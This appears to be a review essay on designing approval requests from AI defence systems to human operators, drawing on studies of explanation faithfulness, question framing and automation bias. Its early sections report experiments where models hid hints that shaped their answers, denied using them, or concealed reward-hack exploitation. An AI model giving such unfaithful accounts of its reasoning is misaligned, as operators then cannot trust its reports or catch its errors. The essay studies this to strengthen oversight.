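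The evidence is mixed on whether models have special knowledge of their own choices. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher, which suggests a small advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The two results are compatible if the advantage is small or appears only in some models or kinds of explanation. Neither result would justify accepting a model's account of itself without testing it.

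### Hints that models do not mention

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known early experiment, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their step-by-step explanations.

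A 2025 Anthropic study extended this research to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and tested whether that working reflects how they reach their answers. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In another experiment, models that learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using them.

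Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. This took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of them the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

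The type of hint mattered more. The acknowledgement rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was presented as coming from a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A defence agent's prompt could easily contain influences like the last two, such as a senior officer's opinion or the agent's previous proposal.

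These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Scoring the same answers differently raises Young's figure to 94.8%. A developer can use the test to compare two models under identical conditions, but a published percentage does not show how often an approval request would be unfaithful.

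An operator would probably see only a model's final answer, so the gap between that answer and the model's working is more directly relevant. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the working mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. An approval request could therefore omit an influence that appears in the logged working. Software could catch some of these omissions by comparing the request with the working before sending it, but it would miss influences that appear in neither.

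### Evidence without planted hints

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests lose their value as models stop following planted hints. The models in Young's experiment still followed between 20% and 45% of them on average. But a test with natural cases also covers ordinary influences on a decision, such as a patient's age. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted those models' answers to 7,000 similar cases.

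The explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions, leaving most of the errors in place. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

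The improvement was 42.8% for judgements about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. A proposal to fire on an unidentified aircraft involves both kinds of judgement, because it depends on what the aircraft is and on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. A test that covered only aircraft identification could therefore overestimate how faithful the whole stated reason was.

A model's stated reasoning can also fail to support its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker in a simulator that could calculate a reference action for every decision. In 13.9% of decisions, the agent estimated the inputs correctly and restated its rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8%. For one model, Haiku, 99.5% of these errors were too cautious. A convoy system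 with the same tendency might state that it stops only above a probability of 0.83, estimate 0.81 and propose to stop anyway. Ordinary software could catch that contradiction by comparing the two numbers.

Examining a model's internal activity does not yet reliably show whether its stated reason is the real one. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions of how a change to the prompt would affect the other model's behaviour. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Changing the prompt and running the model again remains the more dependable test.

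### Whether an unfaithful reason is worse than none

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". Applied to approval requests, the argument has four premises:

1. The operator treats the stated reason as evidence of how the system made its choice.
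2. A convincing reason makes the operator more likely to approve.
3. An unfaithful reason can be equally convincing when the system has chosen badly, because it does not depend on what determined the choice.
4. Without any reason, the operator would know that the choice was unexplained and would examine it more carefully.

If all four are true, an unfaithful reason will lead the operator to approve some bad proposals that they would otherwise have stopped. If Co-Decyber's isolating agent had needed approval to shut off the distance sensor, a fluent sentence about "inconsistent distance readings" could have settled the driver's doubts even if that reason was made up. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because an explanation can persuade people regardless of whether it is faithful or the model is correct.

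The usual reply rejects the first premise, because an operator who checks the evidence directly does not depend on the system's real reason. If the driver can see that the map does not match the road signs, resetting navigation is sensible even if the agent would have proposed it anyway. Zhang, Guo and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful for its purpose and audience. The fourth premise is also doubtful in the convoy, because a busy driver who receives no reason may have nothing to examine and simply approve the action.

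The reply works only for evidence that the operator can check in time. The driver can compare the map with the road but cannot measure the gap between two satellite receivers. The system may also have selected true facts that favour its proposal and left out others, such as the morning's software update. An attacker may have written some of the evidence, a danger that *CyberLLM* (2026) recognises for language models that defend vehicles. The request must therefore mark any text taken from the evidence as quoted.

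Checking the evidence for one request also does not show the operator when to rely on the system next time. A driver who has approved several sensible resets "because the receivers disagree" may assume that the agent monitors the receivers. If it then proposes a reset while they agree, the driver may think it has found some other sign of an attack when it has found none. The argument against unfaithful reasons is therefore strongest where the operator cannot check the evidence or must use past requests to judge when the system is likely to be wrong.

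## How to put the reason as a question

A good question in an approval request is one that the operator can answer and whose answer could change the action. Asking a convoy driver "Has someone hijacked the media module?" doesn't work, because the driver has no way of finding out. "Is the engine running?" doesn't work either, because the system would propose the same action whatever the driver replied. "Did your commander order a change of route?" can meet both conditions, because the driver knows the answer and an ordered detour would explain a position that looks wrong.

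Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, interviewed six spine specialists about software that predicts the success of back-pain treatments and adds a question to its predictions. The specialists wanted undemanding, well-timed questions that fit the case, that they could answer and act on, and that covered things they would not have checked anyway. They doubted that the prototype's questions would help them much, since many concerned routine checks, but thought such questions could help novices or remind a tired clinician to check something. For a ship's officer, a question about whether the aircraft is sending an identification signal would similarly add nothing, because that is one of the first things an officer looks at.

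### Four ways to ask

The convoy's system could question the driver in four ways:

| Form | Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or refuse | "Disconnect the media unit and restart navigation?" | Permission |
| Choose among options | "Disconnect the media unit, stop the convoy or keep driving?" | The driver's priorities |
| Supply a fact | "Did your commander order a change of route?" | Information the system lacks |
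| Judge between hypotheses | "Is this an attack or a fault from this morning's update?", with the evidence for each | The driver's own assessment |

Confirming or refusing takes the least time, but a refusal does not give the driver's reason. A driver who presses "no" may doubt that there is an attack, or may only want to keep the map until after the next junction. A choice among options reveals more. For example, a driver who knows that friendly troops hold the road ahead can choose to keep driving. But the driver has to understand the effects of every option, and the best one may be missing.

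A driver needs no knowledge of security to supply a fact. However, the system then combines the answer with its other evidence and chooses the action, so the request must show the driver what each answer will lead to. Otherwise a driver who truthfully replies that there was no order could stop the convoy without meaning to.

Comparing hypotheses suits an analyst or a ship's officer better than a driver. Liebhaber and Feher report that researchers who interviewed air-defence officers in 1992 recommended a display for comparing hypotheses, with information on how common each kind of event is. There is little evidence that this form improves decisions. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which showing physicians evidence for and against a decision did little to improve their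 diagnostic accuracy but made them more confident. More confidence without more accuracy would be a drawback in an officer deciding whether to fire.

Whatever form the question takes, the operator needs a way to answer "I don't know", but may not use it enough after seeing the system's view. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer questions, and those with access to AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong. A system that needs a fact from the operator could therefore ask for it before showing its proposal.

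### What an answer is worth

The value of asking a question is the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss once the answer is known. In the convoy, the probability of an attack is 80/99, or 0.81. Failing to act during an attack has a loss of 10, and blocking the media module when there is no attack has a loss of 2. The best action now is to block, which has an expected loss of 19/99 × 2, or 0.38. A perfect answer to "Is this an attack?" would remove that loss, so it is worth 0.38.

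Now suppose the system cannot block the module and can only stop the convoy, which causes a loss of 50 if there is no attack. Stopping has an expected loss of 19/99 × 50, or 9.6, while driving on has an expected loss of 80/99 × 10, or 8.1. The best action is to drive on, and a perfect answer is worth 8.1. If blocking were also available, the answer would again be worth only 0.38. A system should therefore look for an action that risks a smaller loss before it asks about one that risks a larger loss.

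A question is worth asking if its value exceeds the expected loss from waiting for the answer. An answer that comes after the convoy has passed the junction means an average loss of 5.7. If the system just waits for the answer, asking about the block is worthwhile only if the chance of a late answer is below 0.38/5.7, or about 7%. The system can avoid most of this risk by blocking just before the junction if the driver has not answered. Asking then takes little more than the driver's attention. Waiting for an answer about stopping causes no such loss, because the system would keep driving without an answer anyway.

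Real answers are sometimes wrong. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss from not acting during one, C the cost of acting by mistake, and r the probability that the driver's answer is right, whether or not there is an attack. The value of asking becomes:

value = min[pL, (1 − p)C] − (1 − r) × [pL + (1 − p)C]

The value of the driver's answer is the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss from following the answer. If the difference is negative, the value is zero, because the system would do better to ignore the answer.

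| Chance that the answer is right | Value when the action is blocking | Value when the action is stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 8.1 |
| 98% | 0.21 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 0 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The driver's opinion about the attack can improve the decision to block only if the driver is right more than 95% of the time, but 55% is enough for the decision to stop. A driver without security training is unlikely to reach 95%, so the system shouldn't ask them whether the attack is real before it blocks the module.

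The driver can still help the system judge how much harm the action would do. Restarting navigation blanks the map for 20 seconds. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the driver needs the map during that time, and that losing it would then do a harm of 50 whether or not there is an attack. If the driver says they need it, the system can leave navigation running, with an expected harm of 8.1. Asking "Do you need the map in the next 20 seconds?" therefore reduces the expected harm by 0.1 × (50 − 8.1), or about 4.2. That is about eleven times the reduction from a perfect answer about the attack, and the driver can answer at a glance.

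The answer to a factual question can also be strong evidence without being conclusive. Suppose the system reached its probability of 0.81 partly because the convoy had left its planned route. The commander has ordered a detour in 80% of such false alarms, but in only 5% of attacks. If the driver confirms that there was an order, the probability of an attack falls to 0.21. If there was no order, it rises to 0.95. Both probabilities are above the 0.17 needed for blocking, so the answer can't change that decision and has no value for it. Only the second is above the 0.83 needed for stopping, so the answer determines whether to stop, and the question is worth 5.8 for that decision.

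Software can search for facts that would change the proposal. The back-pain prototype tries different combinations of patient details and looks for the smallest change with the largest effect on a treatment's predicted success. It then asks whether that change is possible. For one patient, expecting to recover would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. A defence system could similarly search for an unconfirmed fact that would reverse its decision, then ask the operator whether it is true.

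In a later version, Fischer and colleagues give a language model the factors for and against a prediction and have it write the question. A few of the questions mentioned variables not in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. A question therefore needs the same check against the system's record as a stated reason does.

### When a machine should ask

De Lucia and colleagues propose that an agent defer to a person when its confidence is low to moderate, but this rule does not account for how bad a mistake would be. A perfect answer is most valuable when the probability of an attack is exactly at the threshold for acting. That threshold is 0.17 for blocking the module and 0.83 for stopping the convoy, which the rule might treat as high confidence.

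In *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model lists possible next steps for a robot and gives each one a confidence score. Conformal prediction, a procedure with a statistical guarantee, sets the score that a step needs to stay on the list. The robot takes the step if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

To set the cutoff for the convoy, engineers could collect 99 past situations in which they know the right action and record how much confidence the system gave that action. For a 90% guarantee, they would sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.25. If the system now gives blocking 0.55, stopping 0.30 and driving on 0.15, it asks the driver to choose between blocking and stopping. If it gives blocking 0.80, the other two fall below the cutoff and it proposes only blocking.

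The list is guaranteed to include the right action at least 90% of the time, provided new situations are statistically like the old ones. An attacker who changes tactics can break that condition. The operator also has to recognise the right action on the list. In its basic form, the method treats all mistakes alike, so the driver may have to choose between two harmless actions yet not be consulted about a harmful one that the system is confident in.

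Researchers have since tried to reduce unnecessary questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) give the language model examples of reasoning about similar tasks before it scores the options.

### Explanations in the form of questions

A question can also make the operator think. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from those a system asks about a user's preferences before it answers. The best-known experiment on the first kind is reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). Its 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The study compared no feedback, an AI explanation that stated a cause, and an AI explanation phrased as a question. In the convoy, "Someone has hijacked the media unit, because it is sending positions" would become "If the media unit is sending positions,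 does it follow that someone has hijacked it?"

Participants recognised logically flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with the causal explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions increased people's desire to check the information against other sources. That is useful for someone reading a political claim, but an officer with under five minutes to decide about an aircraft may have no time to check.

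A more serious obstacle to applying this result to approval requests is that the AI in the experiment was always correct, so its questions could direct people to flaws it had already identified. A defence system that proposes a bad action usually has not detected its mistake, so its question may direct the operator to the wrong evidence. The participants could also find the answer by thinking about the statement they were shown, but the driver can't work out by thinking alone whether this morning's software update made the media unit send positions.

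Later studies tested related ideas without repeating the experiment, and showed little sign of better accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each made 20 decisions about meals for diabetes, with AI advice and one of six kinds of support. The 18 people who received AI-generated questions did not become significantly more accurate (p = 0.302), whereas those who saw confidence levels did (p = 0.004). With only 18 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

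*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether giving people AI-generated questions to research would help them evaluate an AI consultant's answers. The questions did not improve their judgements overall, and in the first wave of the experiment, people who received them did worse than those who did not. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026), in *Critical Inker*, built a chatbot that questions writers about flaws in their arguments, but their pilot had seven participants and did not measure accuracy. One participant complained that the chatbot asked about something the next sentences already answered.

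Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, design guidance based partly on Danry's experiment, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. For an approval request, that means testing it with drivers or officers under a realistic deadline.

### Wording, order and silence

A leading question assumes what the operator is supposed to judge. "Block the hijacked media unit?" treats the attack as certain. "Is the media unit sending positions because of an attack, this morning's update or something else?" lets the operator judge the cause.

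Even accurate wording can favour one answer. A request could describe an action as 81% likely to be necessary or 19% likely to be a mistake. The estimate is the same, but people often respond differently depending on whether it is presented as a gain or a loss, which psychologists call a framing effect. *Shaping Choices* (2025) reports an experiment in which 274 students read about military operations that could kill civilians. Describing an operation as having a 50% chance of success, instead of a 50% chance of failure, raised its average desirability rating from 5.88 to 6.43. Replacing jargon with simpler wording from an AI raised the rating from 5.74 to 6.48. Neither change significantly affected whether the students chose to act. The plain language that a driver needs may therefore also make a proposal more appealing.

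Stating both the gain and the loss is fairer, but it may not remove the framing effect. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that framing still matters when the descriptions leave nothing out. Designers can check for the effect by showing each version to half of a test group and comparing the approval rates.

The order of the evidence can also affect an officer's judgement. It doesn't change the calculated probability, because multiplying the odds by 20 and then by 4 gives the same result as multiplying by 4 and then by 20. But Liebhaber and Feher cite two studies, one of US Army officers who operate Patriot air-defence missiles and one of US Navy officers, that found the order of information affected the officers' judgements. A request should put the strongest contrary evidence directly after the main supporting evidence,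 so that an officer doesn't have to read a long case for the action first. Testing the reverse order would show whether the arrangement affects the decision.

"Likely" is easy to read but vague. One driver may take it to mean 60% and another 90%, and the threshold for stopping the convoy lies between the two. "Likely, about 8 in 10" gives the driver the word and the number. Liebhaber and Feher also cite research in which graphics reduced bias and risk-taking, so an analyst's screen could show the probability as a bar with the threshold marked.

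The system must also say in the message what will happen if nobody answers. Judged by outcomes alone, the default should be the action with the best expected outcome on the present evidence. For the convoy, that means blocking the module if possible and otherwise driving on.

The default can also influence people who do answer. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make six classic decisions through a chatbot. The participants showed framing effects and status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A driver who reads "The system will disconnect the media unit at the junction" may accept the action because it is already the plan.

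### Two requests about the same aircraft

Suppose the ship's system proposes to warn the unidentified aircraft by radio. The ship has been keeping radio silence, so the warning would reveal its position. A poor request might read:

> "Hostile aircraft closing from enemy coast with no identification. Threat 3.9. Warn it now to save the ship? Yes / No"

A better one would be:

> "An unidentified aircraft is 30 nautical miles away and closing. The threat is medium. It is raised because the aircraft came from a hostile coast, sends no identification signal and is descending. It is lowered because the aircraft is inside a commercial air route and is using weather radar. Do you know of a friendly or civilian aircraft in this area with a faulty identification set? If you do, the system will keep watching. If you answer no, don't know, or don't answer within two minutes, it will send a radio warning,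 which will reveal the ship's position."

"Unidentified" replaces "hostile" because the officer still has to judge whether the aircraft is hostile. "Medium" replaces 3.9 because the number looks more precise than the rating is. The better request adds the evidence that lowers the threat rating directly after the evidence that raises it. It also drops "to save the ship", which mentions only the warning's possible benefit, and states its drawback.

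The new question is about something the officer may know and the system cannot sense. A "yes" lowers the rating from 3.9 to 3.1, so if the system warns aircraft rated above 3.5, the answer changes the action. The request includes the result of each answer, so the officer knows that "no" authorises a warning. "Don't know" has the same result as "no", but because it is a separate option, the officer doesn't have to guess and the log is more accurate.

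The two-minute limit is based on the aircraft's speed. At 250 knots, the aircraft will be about 22 nautical miles away when the time runs out, leaving the pilot 2.8 minutes to reply before it comes within 10 nautical miles. Sending the warning is the default because an unnecessary warning ends the ship's concealment, while silence could leave too little time to find out who is in the aircraft.

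## Whether explanations lead to better approvals and rejections

An explanation improves an operator's decisions if it helps them approve the system's right proposals and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Measuring it takes four counts, because a proposal can be right or wrong and the operator can approve or reject it:

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
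| The proposal is right | A good action goes ahead | The defence loses a good action |
| The proposal is wrong | A bad action goes ahead | The operator prevents a bad action |

Trust, satisfaction and agreement are easier to measure, but they cannot replace counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Trust is the operator's attitude to the system, satisfaction is how much they like the explanation, and agreement is how often they approve. An operator who approves everything always agrees with the system but catches none of its mistakes. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment with software for planning nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them. However, the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted or how confident they were, so interviews alone would have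 made the explanations look more effective than they were.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without weighing the contrary evidence, is only one cause of wrong approvals. If this morning's software update caused both of the convoy's warning signs, a driver who weighed the evidence carefully could still wrongly approve the block, because it was justified by what anyone knew at the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement. An explanation that reduces one tendency can increase the other.

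### When an operator does better than automatic approval

Suppose a defence system proposes 100 actions, 95 of which are right. An operator who rejects 60% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones will, on average, prevent 3 bad actions and block 4.75 good ones, making 93.25 correct decisions. Approving every action would be correct 95 times, so by a simple count of correct decisions, the defence would do better without the operator.

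That count treats all mistakes as equally costly. Let B be the harm done by a bad action and G the loss from refusing a good one. The operator does better than automatic approval if 3B is greater than 4.75G, which means that a bad action must cost more than about 1.6 times as much as a lost good one. In general, let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the operator catches, and f the share of right proposals that the operator refuses. Review is worthwhile if:

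B / G > (1 − w) × f / (w × c)

For the convoy, B/G is 2/10, or 0.2, for blocking the module and 50/10, or 5, for stopping. This operator's review would do more harm than good on proposals to block the module, but would have a net benefit on proposals to stop.

A more reliable system is harder for an operator to improve on. If 99 of the 100 proposals were right, the same operator would prevent an average of 0.6 bad actions and reject 4.95 good ones. The operator's review would then be worthwhile only if a bad action did more than 8.25 times as much harm as the loss of a good one.

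Suppose an explanation makes the operator more willing to approve any proposal. With 95 right proposals out of 100, they now catch only 40% of the wrong ones, but they also refuse only 2% of the right ones. One more bad action goes ahead than before, along with 2.85 more good ones. For blocking, this is a clear gain. For stopping, the extra bad action causes a loss of 50, while the extra good ones prevent a loss of only 28.5. A persuasive explanation can therefore improve results for one action and worsen them for another. To improve both, it would have to make the operator better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Researchers can detect this only if they report the approval rates for right and wrong proposals separately.

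### Displays for pilots and ships' officers

Some early defence experiments gave people explanations without advice. In *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays*, Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995) tested simulated displays for pilots in air combat. The basic display showed each threat's type, speed and direction. Three other versions also showed where the hostile aircraft's missiles could strike, using text, graphics or both. In one experiment, participants picked the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. In another, they judged whether the explanation for a single aircraft was correct.

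Participants could not identify the wrong explanations when they were presented as text. They also remembered the hostile aircraft less well with an explanation than without one, which would matter to an officer who has to reconsider a decision when an aircraft changes course. Participants in the low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions than those in the high-trust condition, and the text-only display made this worse.

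In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997), military pilots then fought each other in a simulator. One display showed the zones from which the pilot's own missiles and the enemy's would succeed, another showed only the enemy's zone, and a third showed neither. Pilots attacked best when they could see both zones, but evaded best when they could see only the enemy's. Seeing both zones also gave them a better understanding of the situation, even though they evaded less well. This suggests choosing the evidence shown to the ship's officer to suit the decision. The range of the ship's own missiles is relevant to a proposal to fire, but may only distract the officer when considering a proposal to turn away.

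The US Navy's research after the Vincennes shooting produced a larger display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested it with eight expert teams in a simulated combat centre. Each team worked through two scenarios with the display and two without it. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many contacts, some highly ambiguous, appeared within a short time.

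With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but the difference disappeared by the end. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The number of warnings they issued did not change.

The panel of evidence for and against an assessment also listed the assumptions behind it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. The officers rated this panel highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this is only their opinion, as Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to measure each panel's separate effect. The panel may also matter in only a minority of cases, because an earlier analysis found that officers matched events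 to familiar patterns in 87% of their exchanges about the situation and built a new story to explain the evidence in 12%.

### Reasons for accepting or rejecting a plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing an approval request in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which offered two plans for each mission and recommended Plan A. Participants could accept it or choose Plan B. One version of the screen showed only the basic plan. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. A third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

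An Australian defence review, Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives separate rates for right and wrong recommendations. The first row below follows from the differences that it reports. The last three columns apply these rates to 100 requests of which 95 are right:

| Information shown | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Bad actions prevented | Good actions lost | Review is worthwhile if B/G exceeds |
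|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 2.75 | 22.8 | 8.3 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 3.35 | 12.35 | 3.7 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 4.05 | 10.45 | 2.6 |

The reasons helped people both approve right proposals and reject wrong ones, so they did more than make people likelier to approve. The information about uncertainty barely affected decisions on right proposals but helped people reject many more of the wrong ones. If the convoy's operators performed like these participants, having them review proposals to stop, for which B/G is 5, would be worse than automatic approval if they saw only the plan, but better if they also saw the reasons. Neither addition slowed people down or increased the workload they reported.

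The projection assumes that people would behave the same way with a system that is right 95% of the time, but they may not. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people consistently made more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment's agent also gave only accurate information to support its recommendations, even when they were wrong, so the results do not apply to unfaithful or mistaken reasons.

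In a related experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, participants guided a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering radio messages. An agent sometimes recommended changing the route. It gave either no reason, a short reason such as dense fog in the area, or the same reason plus the age of the report it came from.

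Participants accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations when given the short reason than when given no reason. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit. The number of right recommendations they refused did not differ between the versions. The age may have cancelled the benefit because "one hour old" left people to work out for themselves whether the fog had cleared. A request to the convoy driver should therefore follow any extra fact with what it implies, as in "The report is an hour old, so the fog may have gone."

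In this experiment, the version with the short reason led to the fewest wrong approvals, but participants gave it the lowest questionnaire scores for trust and usability. A developer who used those scores to choose among the three versions would have rejected it.

Bhaskara found five studies of this kind. Their results generally support giving the agent's reasons, but are mixed on whether to add predictions or uncertainty. Chen and colleagues suggested that the proposed action and its predicted result might be enough when time is short, but as of 2017 nobody had tested this.

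### Explanations that persuade whether or not the system is right

Studies outside defence have commonly found that explanations increase acceptance without improving judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The operator above who became readier to approve anything shows the same pattern.

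The effect of an explanation can depend on who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, and people with experience 36.9% of the time. The experienced group switched more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart. A format that works for a security analyst may therefore mislead a driver, and vice versa.

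One remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of doing this, such as requiring people to decide first. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports that these methods slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, they did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked them least. The experiments on explanations phrased as questions had a similar aim and mixed results.

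Another remedy is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking. In their experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer much easier to spot. The convoy driver can make an easy check of this kind by comparing the map with the road signs.

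*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Including an explanation made no significant difference to this result. By the same standard, the operator in the worked example would count as a loss, with 93.25 correct decisions instead of 95, even if the 3 bad actions prevented were strikes on airliners. The combinations did gain where people alone were better than the AI. An operator is most likely to outperform the system when they know something it cannot sense, such as an order to take a detour.

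### Automation bias among cadets

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in a military task in which the advice came without explanations. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 similarly educated young people from nine countries. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

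In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for age, skill and other differences.

The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is a reason for requests to state how thoroughly engineers have tested the system in similar conditions, at least for trained operators. The difference between the groups may not be due to training, because the cadets also had more experience with AI and took the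 survey three years after the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be strong evidence of algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably much too high. The analysis seems to include many trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave the advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 trials. The published analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

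### Security analysts and wrong verdicts

Security analysts make similar decisions about alerts all day. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an assistant made by Microsoft, Bono's employer, that judges whether a reported email is malicious and gives a brief reason. Of the 167 analysts in the trial, 56 saw the assistant's verdicts, reasons and approximate accuracy, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The assistant made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue of 25 by giving one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict, both with plausible reasons.

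| Assistant's verdict | Analysts who reached the same verdict with the assistant | Analysts who reached it without |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. These verdicts moved the analysts' judgements towards "not malicious" whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and the effect was at least as large when the verdicts were wrong.

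Fewer false alarms can still justify more missed attacks. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the assistant's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. In 100 such verdicts, the assistant would lead to about 20 fewer false alarms and about 1.5 more missed attacks. This is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the trial's scoring, catching an attack was worth four times as much as correctly clearing an email, but on a warship's network the ratio could be far higher.

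Bono concludes that the analysts did not simply accept the "malicious" verdicts. The evidence is weak, because each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, and a test with so few decisions could miss a moderate effect. The trial also did not separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reason, so analysts might have followed a "not malicious" verdict just as often without a reason.

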